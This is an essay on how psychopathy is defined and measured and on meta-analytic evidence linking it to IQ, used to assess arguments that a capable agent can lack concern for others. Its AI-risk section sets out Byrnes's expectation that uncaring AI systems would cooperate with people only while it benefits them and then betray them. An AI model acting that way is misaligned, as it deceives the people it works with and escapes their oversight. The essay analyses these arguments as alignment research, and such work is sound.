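# Psychopathy, cognitive ability and the idea of a capable agent without concern for others

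## What psychopathy is, how it is measured, and what competence means

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that combines a lack of empathy and remorse with manipulativeness, impulsivity and antisocial behaviour. Everyone has these traits to some degree, which psychologists measure. People at the high end seldom care about others' welfare for its own sake, though they may attend to it when it serves their own ends. Writers on artificial intelligence cite them as proof that a mind can be capable without caring about others. How well they support that claim depends on what "psychopathy" and "capable" mean, and researchers have used both words in several different senses.

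### Cleckley's portrait

In 1806 the French physician Philippe Pinel described patients who had outbursts of reckless and violent behaviour although their reasoning seemed intact. The German psychiatrist Julius Koch introduced the word "psychopathic" in 1888, and for decades afterwards doctors applied it to almost any lasting disorder of character. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley narrowed it to one type of patient, whom he knew from his work in a large psychiatric hospital. These patients were friendly, articulate and calm, had no delusions, and could discuss their situation sensibly, yet they wrecked nearly everything they took up.

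Cleckley drew up 16 criteria from his cases. Noba's *Psychopathy*, a teaching module by the psychologist Christopher Patrick, sorts them into signs of apparent mental health, signs of deviant behaviour, and signs of impaired feeling and attachment. The first criterion is superficial charm and good intelligence. Later criteria include poor judgement, failure to learn from experience, unreliability, incapacity for love, and lack of remorse or of any life plan. Cleckley's patients stole and forged "for astonishingly small stakes", at risks an ordinary crook would have refused, and they tended to break off any activity, honest or criminal, once it began to go well.

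He thought that a single defect explained both the patients' outward calm and their ruined lives. All their emotions were shallow, so they did not learn from the consequences of their actions. Later experiments have narrowed this claim. According to Berg, Smith and colleagues, in *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality* (2013), people with psychopathy have trouble specifically with learning from punishment, and even this improves when something they want, such as money, is at stake.

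Cleckley also described a businessman, a scientist, a physician and a psychiatrist who had the same inner make-up but kept their careers. He called them incomplete manifestations of the disorder, so his definition of full psychopathy included failure in life. It also included good intelligence, a criterion he based on his impressions of the patients who came to him, without a comparison group.

Few of his patients were cruel. Most of the harm they did was not physical and came from impulsive selfishness. Writers who worked with criminals described a harsher character. In the 1960s, William and Joan McCord treated "guiltlessness" and "lovelessness" as central, while others stressed aggression and preying on victims. Today's instruments draw on both descriptions in different proportions.

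### The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare used Cleckley's criteria as the starting point for the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a rating scale that is now the standard measure of psychopathy in prisons and forensic hospitals. It has 20 items. A trained rater scores each item 0 if it does not apply to the person, 1 if it applies to some degree and 2 if it clearly applies, so totals run from 0 to 40.

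A rater scores the PCL-R from an interview and records, and the person assessed fills in nothing. The test's publisher, MHS, estimates in *HARE PCL-R®: 2nd Ed* that the interview takes 90 to 120 minutes and the records about another hour. Raters need the records because the person may lie fluently in the interview. In *Welcome to "Without Conscience"*, on his website, Hare asks that clinicians who use the scale have an advanced degree, registration with a professional body, experience with forensic populations and training in the PCL-R. He also advises averaging the scores of two independent raters where possible, since a wrong score can do the person considerable harm. Raters agree well in research settings. In *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders*, a second rater scored about a sixth of the sample, and the two sets of scores agreed at 0.83,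 where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters in ordinary casework tend to agree less well.

Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, or facets. The facets pair off into two broader factors.

| Factor | Facet | Number of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | Interpersonal | 4 | superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying |
| Factor 1 | Affective | 4 | lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy |
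| Factor 2 | Lifestyle | 5 | impulsivity, irresponsibility, lack of realistic long-term goals |
| Factor 2 | Antisocial | 5 | poor control of behaviour, early conduct problems, many kinds of crime |

The item lists come from *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of moral decisions that used the German version of the scale. Factor 1 contributes at most 16 points and Factor 2 at most 20. The other two items, on promiscuity and short-lived marriages, belong to no facet and add up to 4 more points.

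Hare's manual sets the cutoff for a diagnosis of psychopathy at 30. Factor 1 and the two items outside both factors add up to only 20 points, so anyone who reaches the cutoff must also score at least 10 points on Factor 2, which matters for any claim about self-control. European researchers often use a cutoff of 25, as *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* notes. Some researchers who score from files without an interview also use 25, because raters who work from files tend to give high scorers slightly lower totals, according to *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*. Someone classed as a psychopath in one study may therefore not meet the cutoff in another.

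The PCL-R gives more weight than Cleckley's criteria to a deviant way of life and to crime, a shift that *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* traces to Hare's model of the condition. It also drops good intelligence and most of Cleckley's other signs of health. Because no item on the checklist credits a person for being clever, researchers can test whether high scorers are clever without the definition settling the answer in advance. They cannot test planning as cleanly, because impulsivity and the lack of long-term goals are themselves items.

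### Questionnaires and the triarchic model

The PCL-R suits people who have a criminal record and an extensive case file. It takes hours per person and several items refer directly to crime, so researchers who study students, employees or the general public mostly use self-report questionnaires. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale derives from the PCL-R and has the same four-part structure. The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale is also common.

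The psychologists Scott Lilienfeld and Brian Andrews designed the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, whose revised version has 154 items, to cover the personality traits in the historical descriptions but not criminal acts. Its scales form two main groups. Fearless dominance covers social influence, immunity to stress and lack of fear, while self-centred impulsivity covers egocentricity, exploitation of others, rebelliousness and lack of planning. The two factors in the PCL-R are moderately correlated, but according to Noba the two groups in this inventory are uncorrelated, so knowing that someone is fearless and dominant doesn't help predict whether they are impulsive and selfish.

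Berg and colleagues report that total scores on the main self-report questionnaires correlate moderately to highly with ratings by interviewers and observers, despite the concern that manipulative people will not describe themselves honestly. This is good enough for research on groups, but it does not make the instruments interchangeable. Few undergraduates who score in the top tenth of their class on a questionnaire would score 30 on the PCL-R.

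Patrick, Don Fowles and Robert Krueger proposed the triarchic model in 2009 to bring some order to this. It splits psychopathy into three traits:

- Boldness is social confidence, emotional resilience and a taste for adventure. It corresponds closely to fearless dominance.
- Meanness is lack of empathy and of attachment to others, contempt for them, and readiness to exploit or hurt them.
- Disinhibition is weak impulse control, poor regulation of emotion, hostility and little regard for later consequences.

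The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, a 58-item questionnaire, scores each trait separately. The traits also seem to differ in their biology. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype-based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* cites work linking boldness to a weaker bodily reaction to threat, and disinhibition to weaknesses in the brain systems for inhibition and executive function (the mental processes used to inhibit responses, hold information in mind, switch between tasks and plan).

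In these terms, Cleckley's patients were bold and disinhibited, while the PCL-R mainly picks out people who are mean and disinhibited. Psychologists still dispute whether boldness is part of psychopathy. Under the model, a person qualifies as psychopathic if they are highly disinhibited and also highly bold, highly mean or both. The Noba module leaves open whether someone who is bold and mean but controls his impulses counts as psychopathic, and gives the ruthless financier of the film *Wall Street* as an example. Most people have someone like him in mind when they imagine a capable agent without concern for others.

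### Neighbouring labels, and what "psychopath" means here

Antisocial personality disorder is the official psychiatric diagnosis nearest to psychopathy, and the two are easy to confuse. The first two editions of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, followed Cleckley. The editors of the third edition, in 1980, wanted different clinicians to agree on diagnoses, so they replaced his portrait with a list of behaviour: fighting, lying, stealing and truancy in childhood, then repeated rule-breaking, aggression and irresponsibility in adult life. Hare and others objected that the new criteria largely left out charm, deceitfulness and shallow emotion. Someone can meet the criteria through years of hot-tempered, drug-fuelled offending and still feel guilt and love. Berg and colleagues estimate that the diagnosis is two to three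 times as common in prisons as a high PCL-R score. *Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms* notes that psychopathy is not an explicit diagnosis in either the current American manual or the World Health Organization's classification.

"Sociopath" has no fixed meaning. The psychologist George Partridge introduced "sociopathy" around 1930 to stress the social causes of the condition. Some authors now use it as a synonym for psychopathy, others only for antisocial behaviour arising from social disadvantage, and others for antisocial personality disorder. Readers therefore need to check what a study of "sociopaths" measured before applying its findings to psychopathy.

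Evidence from both the PCL-R and the Psychopathic Personality Inventory suggests that psychopathy is a continuum. Some early studies suggested that psychopaths differ in kind from everyone else, but researchers have mostly failed to replicate that result. "Psychopaths" is shorthand for people who score high, often above a cutoff chosen for convenience. A person who scores 29 on the PCL-R hardly differs from one who scores 31. Even people with the same score can differ a good deal, and cluster studies of offenders with high totals have found one group that is emotionally stable and another that is anxious, impulsive and aggressive. Researchers still debate whether psychopathy is one syndrome or several traits that happen to intersect, according to *Psychopathic Personality*, the Association for Psychological Science's introduction to a long review of the field.

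### Three kinds of competence

"Capable" also needs defining, because studies of psychopathy measure at least three kinds of competence by different methods, and a person can have one kind without the others.

Intelligence tests measure how well someone solves short problems with known answers, involving vocabulary, patterns, arithmetic and memory. Scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) of 15. The examiner chooses the tasks and keeps the person at them for an hour or two, so the test doesn't show whether the person will use the same ability next month, unsupervised, on a problem of their own.

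Control of one's conduct over time is the ability to hold back impulses, keep to a plan and give weight to future consequences. Psychologists test it with laboratory tasks of executive function and with choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. Someone who prefers 50 dollars today to 100 in six months shows steep delay discounting, which means that rewards quickly lose value for them as the wait grows. Psychologists also use questionnaires and facts about a person's life, such as whether they have kept jobs and paid debts.

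Achievement in the world covers income, rank, reputation and, in research on offenders, staying out of prison. The choice of measure can change the result. An uncaught swindler counts as a success when judged by convictions, but perhaps as a failure when judged by steady employment. Achievement also depends on family money, luck and how other people respond, so it measures ability imperfectly.

Cleckley's typical patient had the first kind of competence but not the second, and so seldom had the third for long. The claim that "psychopaths are highly capable" may be true of one kind of competence and false of another.

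### Reading r and d

Most of the studies report their results in one of two statistics. The correlation r shows how closely two measures move together across people. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. The heights of fathers and their grown sons correlate at about .5, roughly the same as Factor 1 and Factor 2 of the PCL-R. Researchers can also use r to predict one score from another. If psychopathy and intelligence correlated at −.1, a person one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would have an expected IQ 1.5 points below average, which is a tenth of a standard deviation.

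The statistic d compares two groups. It is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The psychologist Jacob Cohen, whose rules of thumb most researchers follow, called a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In his example, the heights of 15- and 16-year-old girls differ by a d of about 0.2, which is hard to notice, and those of 13- and 18-year-old girls differ by about 0.8, which is easy to see. On an intelligence test, these values equal 3 and 12 points.

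For two groups of equal size, d converts to r by the formula r = d / √(d² + 4), so a d of 0.2 is an r of about .10, and a d of 0.8 is an r of about .37. Even with a large difference between averages, the groups overlap. At a d of 0.8, if scores follow a bell curve, about one person in five in the lower group scores above the average of the higher group.

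## The argument from psychopathy to capable agents without concern for others

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, works on the safety of AI that would learn and make decisions the way a human brain does, which does not exist yet. In a talk for EleutherAI, an AI research group, he argued that because high-functioning sociopaths exist, it must be possible to run a brain-like algorithm with no built-in motivation towards compassion or friendship. He thought building one would be "strictly easier" than building a compassionate one, because programmers would have to add compassion to the code and do not yet know how.

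Byrnes's argument depends on dividing the brain into two parts. He estimates that about 96 per cent of the brain by volume starts out knowing nothing and learns from experience, though he says neuroscientists disagree about this. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and steers the learning part with rewards and punishments. This steering part includes curiosity and social instincts, such as the drive to be kind to friends. He thinks a mind could become generally intelligent without kindness, and cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence, but that it might never learn enough to do so without curiosity. He similarly argues that an engineer copying human intelligence could leave out the cerebellum, because some people make plans and live independently without one.

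Byrnes qualified the example during the talk, saying he thinks high-functioning sociopaths do have some social instincts, though "very different" ones from other people's. When a listener asked about psychopathy, he said he had read many inconsistent accounts of how it differs from sociopathy and treated the two as the same.

He argued the point at more length in *response to nostalgebraist* (2024), a reply to a blogger's essay on how people should feel about a future ruled by AI. There he mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023, and a man he knows who runs research at a major university and has held powerful government posts. He calls such people "something close to an existence proof", meaning an example that shows a thing is possible. He cites no clinical assessment of either man.

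### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Some people have very little concern for others.
2. Some of those people are generally competent.
3. Their lack of concern does not itself destroy competence.

The conclusion is that competence does not require concern for others.

If the second premise is true without qualification, the third is hardly needed, because one thoroughly competent person without concern for others would already show that competence and lack of concern can go together. Byrnes needs the third premise because the people in his examples are not thoroughly competent. He grants that sociopaths have "typical areas of incompetence", such as an unusually strong aversion to tedious work that would advance their own long-term plans. A strategic agent must be able to control its conduct over time, and this aversion is a weakness in that ability. To get from gifted people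 with a serious flaw to an agent without it, he has to show that indifference to others doesn't cause the flaw.

### What would defeat them

Few readers will doubt that some people have very little concern for others, but such people are hard to identify for study. Only the four affective items of the PCL-R measure concern directly, and a person who scored zero on all four could still pass the usual cutoff, because the other items are worth up to 32 points. Such a profile must be rare, since the facets tend to rise together, but a study that reports only total scores may still mix people who feel little for others with people who are mainly reckless.

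Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who wrote *Psychopathy Unmasked*, makes the much broader objection that experiments have refuted or failed to support virtually every claim about psychopathy, according to The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*. If people with high psychopathy scores turned out to care about others roughly as much as anyone does, the argument would lose its usual evidence. The premise could still be true, since it requires only that a few very uncaring people exist, whatever psychologists call them.

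Byrnes's remark about different social instincts also applies here. People who care little about others' welfare may still want admiration, status or revenge, and those wants may keep them working. If so, they would show that a person can be competent without compassion, but not that an agent can be competent without any social drives.

A low average score among people high in psychopathy would not refute the premise that some of them are generally competent. If they averaged 12 points lower than other people on intelligence tests, about one in five would still score above the other people's average. Serious evidence against the premise would require a search for uncaring people with long records of planning and achievement, in the places where they are likely to be, that found none. Finding none in prisons would be weak evidence. A high IQ in an uncaring person would not be enough to confirm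 the premise either, since that person might still be unable to carry out a plan. Bankman-Fried is an awkward example for this reason, because the enormous business he built collapsed.

The claim that lack of concern does not itself destroy competence is the hardest to test, because it is about causes. Byrnes thinks that sociopaths' lack of guilt and their aversion to tedium are separate effects of one cause in the brain, though he says he cannot prove it. In the comments under his essay he suggests, with low confidence, that the cause is often under-arousal, a general weakness in the body's reactions. He cites reports that a low resting heart rate in the young predicts violent crime in adulthood, and that a stimulant drug improved the behaviour of severely callous children. A person with this condition might feel little when someone else is in distress and also find dull work unbearable.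 A machine need not have the condition, so it could lack concern for others and still tolerate dull work.

This explanation is coherent, but little evidence supports it. The fact that heart rate predicts violence doesn't explain why a man abandons his own projects. The premise would be false if caring about other people and caring about one's own future depended on the same mental capacity, because nobody could then lose one and keep the other. People who lack concern for others but plan normally would be good evidence for the premise.

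Lack of concern might also reduce competence indirectly by making cooperation harder, since most large undertakings need other people's help. Byrnes answers that companies cooperate all the time without caring about each other's profits. They sign contracts, put money in escrow, inspect each other's accounts and ask around about a partner's reputation. He concedes that contracts cannot perfectly replace all the benefits of altruism, and that such cooperation depends on trusted courts and institutions. Where those are weak, he notes, partners meet each other's families before signing anything. Companies are also an imperfect example because most of the people in them feel concern for others and may bring some of it to work.

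### Two stronger claims

The premises, if true, show only that a competent agent without concern for others is possible. They do not show that such an agent would behave like a psychopath, so that an uncaring machine would lie as psychopaths lie and make the mistakes they make. Evidence that much of psychopaths' conduct comes from traits other than indifference would defeat that further claim, and the petty, risky thefts of Cleckley's patients are some evidence of this. Indifference to their victims explains why the patients felt free to steal, but not why they took such risks for so little gain.

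Byrnes expects AI systems without kindness to cooperate with people as long as cooperation benefits the systems, and to betray people once it no longer does. That takes patience, which Cleckley's patients conspicuously lacked. A company that honours a contract until it finds a profitable way out may be a closer model for this behaviour than a psychopath.

A different claim is that the rate of psychopathy in humans predicts how common uncaring agents will be. That rate depends on human genes and upbringing, so it would be a guide to AI systems only if developers produced minds by a process that closely resembled birth and childhood. Evidence that training works on different principles, or that the share of uncaring systems changes with the training method, would remove the basis for the prediction.

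In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, Byrnes imagines an optimist who points out that almost no mind anyone has met, human or language model, is a ruthless sociopath. Byrnes replies that minds do not appear out of nowhere, and he bases his own prediction on how goal-directed AI systems find their actions, not on human psychopaths. His reply applies equally to a pessimist who points to the psychopaths in boardrooms.

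In a related dispute in the comments under the 2024 essay, one reader expects that AI systems trained among other agents would often become kind, and would be surprised if a world made up entirely of sociopaths were the only stable result. Byrnes answers that agents can interact repeatedly, to their mutual benefit, without anything like kindness, and gives the example of a craft brewer and his yeast. Experiments on how AI systems turn out under different kinds of training could settle the question, but evidence about human psychopathy can't.

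### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the general claim behind this argument the orthogonality thesis. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

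One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and then want to do it. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. On his view, someone can agree that an act is wrong, not care, and do it anyway, which is how many people imagine a psychopath. Hume's view supports Bostrom's argument, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs did motivate by themselves, a highly intelligent agent might never form them or might have stronger desires.

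The thesis is relevant to the premise that lack of concern does not itself destroy competence. If almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so are goals that leave other people out, and the failures of actual psychopaths have some cause besides lack of concern. The thesis does not help settle whether very uncaring people exist or whether any of them are competent, because those are factual questions about human beings.

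Psychopathy gives the thesis only modest support. Bostrom regards human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. A competent psychopath would belong to that cluster too, and so would be weak evidence about superhuman intelligence or the stranger goals Bostrom imagines, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. By the same reasoning, the thesis could be true of machines even if every psychopath were incompetent.

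Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is broader than what an IQ test measures. A psychopath who has a high IQ but cannot carry out a plan is not a clear case of high intelligence in Bostrom's sense, so he is a poor illustration of the thesis.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that if any human has ever had a certain goal, and if people can build human-level AI at all, then they could build one with that goal. This follows directly if the AI is a digital copy of that person's brain, and he calls it a reasonable assumption for other designs. A digital copy of a competent psychopath would therefore be a competent artificial agent without much concern for others, although it would also inherit any impatience the original had.

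Armstrong separates the question of whether an agent with a given goal can exist from whether anyone could build it. Bostrom likewise warns that his thesis does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligent system any goal they choose.

### The opposite inference

Some commenters in online forums about AI risk draw the opposite conclusion from the same human evidence. They say that antisocial personality disorder goes with lower intelligence, and that higher IQ goes with less crime and violence. They infer that intelligence tends towards goodness, so a superintelligent machine would probably be good. One of them could not find an eminent mathematician or physicist with the disorder, and challenges readers to find one. He proposes that everyone starts out well disposed, and that trauma turns people antisocial when they have fewer mental resources to cope with it.

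Armstrong opens his paper with a similar survey of scientists and takes it to show that brilliance and ethics vary independently. His list includes the humane Charles Darwin, but also Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's lethal biological-warfare experiments on prisoners. Such lists are weak evidence for either side, because their compilers choose the names and few eminent scientists have had a psychiatric assessment.

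The link between intelligence and crime is better established, but crime is a poor measure of concern for others. Intelligent people may commit fewer crimes because they can earn a good living legally, and they may also get caught less often. Another commenter reports that general cognitive ability has little relation to compassion or to personality in general.

The main reply is that people should not extend a correlation found in humans to minds far outside the human range. A defender of this reply on one forum argued that large rockets blow up less often than small ones, but it would be mad to build one a hundred times larger than the Saturn V and trust it to be safe. His opponent answered that large rockets are safer because their builders spend more on testing, and asked for an equivalent explanation of why clever people behave better. Part of the explanation is that society pays clever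 people well for keeping its rules and punishes those it catches breaking them. Neither would necessarily restrain a machine that can take what it wants and escape punishment.

In his writing on brain-like AI, Byrnes sees no obvious correlation between intelligence and good aims. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and kind, while William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor who later campaigned for eugenics, was brilliant and, in Byrnes's opinion, contemptible. Byrnes would be quite hesitant to extrapolate even a robust relationship in humans, or a robust absence of one, far beyond the normal human range. By that reasoning, we can't predict a kind superintelligence from kind geniuses, or an indifferent one from the lack of a trend in humans. The existence argument is unaffected because it needs only one example, not a trend. The claim that psychopathy models an artificial agent's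 behaviour is more vulnerable, because it extends a whole pattern of human conduct to a mind that may share almost nothing else with ours.

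## Intelligence test scores of people high in psychopathy

Cleckley thought his patients were intelligent, and his case histories seem to support him. Independent raters who read 15 of them judged all but one patient to be of above-average or superior intelligence. Watts, Salekin and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopathy: Relations With Three Conceptions of Intelligence*, mention this exercise and other researchers' reasons for distrusting such cases. Most of Cleckley's patients were educated and of average or high social standing, and he may have written up only the most striking cases. Cleckley himself was uneasy about the word "intelligence" and put it in quotation marks in 1946, because people with such good minds kept doing foolish things.

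### The average across studies

Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, searched for all studies up to May 2017 that used a standardised intelligence test and also measured psychopathy or a related disorder. They left out tests of working memory, which belongs to executive function, and included 94 studies. These provided 105 correlations between total psychopathy score and overall IQ. The average correlation was −.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true averages that fits the data) of −.10 to −.04. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018) reported that the 105 correlations came from 27,094 people.

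O'Boyle and colleagues had pooled a narrower set of studies in 2013 and found no association between psychopathy and intelligence. They were studying the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people), which psychologists devised to describe the general population, so they left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and children. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because researchers have often measured psychopathy in all three groups.

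However, the gap probably explains little of the disagreement. In the 2019 data, the 39 correlations from schools, universities and the general population average −.06, and the 56 from prisons and similar institutions average −.08. Prison samples are distorted because courts do not select people at random, but this hardly changes the average here.

Sample size matters more. The 105 correlations come from samples of about 258 people each, small enough that chance alone can easily shift r by .12 in either direction. If the true correlation were −.07 everywhere, only about one such study in five would produce a statistically significant result, and a researcher would need about 1,600 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Most of the studies will therefore appear to show no relation when read individually, even though pooling them gives a small negative one.

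A correlation of −.07 means that psychopathy scores account for about half of 1 per cent of the differences between people in IQ. Some writers call this a weak negative relation and others call it no relation. *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the 2019 analysis, describes psychopathy as "either very weakly inversely related to, or simply not a correlate of intelligence".

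The 105 results vary widely, and about 83 per cent of that variation is more than chance would produce. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues tested whether it could be explained by the kind of IQ test, the psychopathy measure, the country, the participants' age or several other features. Only sex made a clear difference. The average correlation was −.19 in samples of women, from 14 correlations, and −.03 in samples of men, from 51, which is too close to zero to count as a relation. The researchers had not expected this difference and ask for it to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

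Journals tend to prefer striking results, which could have skewed the average. The team ran two statistical checks for missing studies and found no sign of bias. The 13 unpublished correlations average only −.02, but this is not reliably different from the average of the published ones.

The forum commenters who link antisocial personality disorder to lower intelligence are right about the direction of the relationship. The average correlation for that diagnosis is −.13, from 14 correlations and 2,151 people. For conduct disorder, its counterpart in childhood and adolescence, it is −.11, from 23 correlations and 23,171 people. Both correlations look slightly stronger than the one for psychopathy, but the intervals overlap, and the three do not differ significantly.

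### What a correlation of −.07 means for one person

Suppose that psychopathy scores and IQ both follow bell curves. A person's expected IQ is then

expected IQ = 100 + 15 × r × z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the person exceeds the average in psychopathy. Someone two standard deviations up, who scores higher than about 98 people in 100, has an expected IQ of 100 + 15 × (−.07) × 2, or 97.9.

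IQ scores among people this high in psychopathy vary around the expected value of 97.9 with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − r²), or 14.96. Knowing the psychopathy score therefore barely narrows the range of likely IQs. An IQ of 130 is 32.1 points, or 2.15 standard deviations, above the expected value. If scores follow a bell curve, about 1.6 per cent of people this high in psychopathy would score above 130, compared with 2.3 per cent of the whole population. About 44 per cent would score above 100.

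Under the same assumptions, roughly 340 people in a city of a million would score more than two standard deviations above average in both psychopathy and IQ, compared with about 520 if the two traits were unrelated. Clever people with very high psychopathy scores are therefore rarer than expected by chance. At least as far as test intelligence goes, this does not undermine the argument that capable, uncaring minds exist, because that argument needs only a few examples.

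The counts are rough because psychopathy scores in the general population do not follow a bell curve. Most people score near zero, a few score much higher, and most studies include few people with the highest scores.

### The four facets

A total psychopathy score combines traits that relate differently to intelligence. The table gives the pooled results from Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues. Each cell shows the average correlation, its 95 per cent interval and the number of correlations averaged.

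| Psychopathy measure | Overall IQ | Verbal IQ | Non-verbal IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | −.07 (−.10 to −.04; 105) | −.12 (−.16 to −.07; 39) | −.05 (−.09 to −.01; 28) |
| Factor 1 | .01 (−.03 to .04; 73) | −.04 (−.09 to .01; 42) | −.03 (−.08 to .01; 34) |
| Interpersonal facet | .14 (.00 to .28; 11) | −.03 (−.11 to .05; 11) | .05 (−.26 to .35; 9) |
| Affective facet | −.16 (−.27 to −.05; 12) | −.18 (−.26 to −.10; 10) | −.12 (−.18 to −.07; 8) |
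| Factor 2 | −.09 (−.12 to −.06; 59) | −.16 (−.23 to −.09; 33) | −.09 (−.15 to −.03; 28) |
| Lifestyle facet | −.05 (−.17 to .06; 11) | −.19 (−.28 to −.11; 11) | −.17 (−.21 to −.12; 9) |
| Antisocial facet | −.12 (−.33 to .10; 6) | −.18 (−.25 to −.10; 9) | −.20 (−.47 to .10; 7) |
| Boldness or fearless dominance | .15 (.05 to .24; 6) | .06 (−.06 to .18; 4) | .05 (−.03 to .13; 4) |

Factor 1 looks unrelated to intelligence, but its two halves have opposite relationships with IQ. Charming, grandiose and deceitful people score slightly higher on IQ tests, and people who lack empathy and remorse score slightly lower. A study that reports only the Factor 1 score or the total psychopathy score will not show this difference.

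The affective facet is closest to concern for others, so its row matters most here. Its correlations with all three kinds of IQ are negative, with intervals that exclude zero. According to Watts and colleagues, Neumann and Hare also found in a large community sample that the affective traits had the strongest negative relation with verbal IQ.

At r = −.16, someone two standard deviations above average in callousness has an expected IQ of about 95 and a 0.9 per cent chance of exceeding 130. In the imaginary city, about 180 people in a million would be extreme on both traits. The interval around the correlation is wide, and its ends give expected IQs of about 92 and 98. This row is the best support for the view that intelligence brings goodness with it, but the support is weak, because at this correlation IQ accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in callousness.

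The positive correlation for the interpersonal facet is less certain, because the lower end of its interval is at zero. It also does not fit well with the verbal and non-verbal figures in the table. Overall IQ combines the two kinds of score, so a correlation of .14 with overall IQ should appear at about that strength in at least one of them, and it appears in neither. The three figures come from different studies, which may explain the mismatch.

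Other evidence points the same way. Salekin and colleagues found a modest positive relation between interpersonal traits and verbal intelligence in detained children and adolescents. Vitacco and colleagues found a very strong positive relation between interpersonal traits and overall intelligence in jail inmates, although the inmates' total psychopathy scores had no significant relation to IQ. In *Clarifying the Relationship between Psychopathy and Intelligence* (2020), a study of 253 people living outside institutions, those who scored higher on manipulation had larger vocabularies, while those with stronger affective traits did worse at saying what two things have in common, a standard test of verbal reasoning.

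*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* suggests a possible explanation: people with such traits need a certain level of intelligence to exploit others effectively. On this view, less intelligent manipulators are soon found out and no longer seem manipulative. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that manipulative charm may have led Cleckley to believe his patients had good intelligence.

In the pooled data, people high in psychopathy are weaker mainly in verbal IQ. In a statistical model that included both verbal and non-verbal IQ, the two together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in psychopathy, and verbal IQ accounted for 91 per cent of that. Cleckley's articulate patients would lead one to expect strong verbal ability instead.

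The lifestyle and antisocial facets both correlate at nearly −.2 with verbal and non-verbal IQ, but more weakly with overall IQ. The authors suspect that this odd pattern is a statistical artefact. The estimate for the antisocial facet and overall IQ is based on only six correlations, and its interval is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

Boldness correlates slightly with higher IQ (.15), again based on only six correlations. Psychologists who count boldness as part of psychopathy will therefore tend to find higher IQs among high scorers than those who don't.

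### IQ at 8 and psychopathy at 48

Almost all of these studies measured both traits at about the same time, so the low scores could result from how people high in psychopathy live. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues point out in their 2018 version that they may miss school through truancy or suspension, or spend time in prison, and so lose the modest IQ boost from education.

Kavish and colleagues could test this with the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development, which has followed 411 boys from a white working-class part of London since they were about eight. At that age they took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test, and a 50-word vocabulary test. Forty years later, 292 had complete data, including a rating on the screening version of Hare's checklist, which has 12 items and is scored from 0 to 24. The men who dropped out did not differ significantly from the rest in childhood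 IQ, social class or criminal convictions.

Childhood IQ correlated at −.24 with total psychopathy at age 48, more than three times the pooled figure. The correlation was −.26 for the antisocial facet and −.19 for the affective and lifestyle facets. For the interpersonal facet it was −.07, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this size and does not support the idea that charming manipulators are brighter. Non-verbal scores predicted psychopathy at least as well as vocabulary did (−.23 versus −.18). Adjusting for the father's occupation made little difference.

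These men took the test at age eight, so years of missed schooling cannot explain their lower scores. The result does not show that low intelligence causes psychopathy, because an earlier genetic or social influence could have affected both.

The figure of −.24 amounts to a modest difference in IQ points, although it is larger in magnitude than −.07. A man with a rating of about 11, two standard deviations above the group's average, had an expected childhood IQ of about 93, against 98 for the group as a whole. Very few of the men were close to a diagnosis. The average rating was 3.5, and the highest was 17, which is proportionally equivalent to a little under 30 on the full PCL-R.

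Antisocial behaviour also accounted for about half of the average man's points. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the better-established link between lower intelligence and offending more than callousness. But the correlation of −.19 for the affective facet suggests that offending doesn't fully explain the overall correlation.

### Undergraduates and emotional intelligence

Watts and colleagues gave 1,257 students at a public university in the south-eastern United States, 70 per cent of them women, a short form of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and two sets of ability tests. The first set covered vocabulary and abstract reasoning. The second was based on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory that intelligence has an analytical, a creative and a practical side, with practical intelligence being roughly street smarts.

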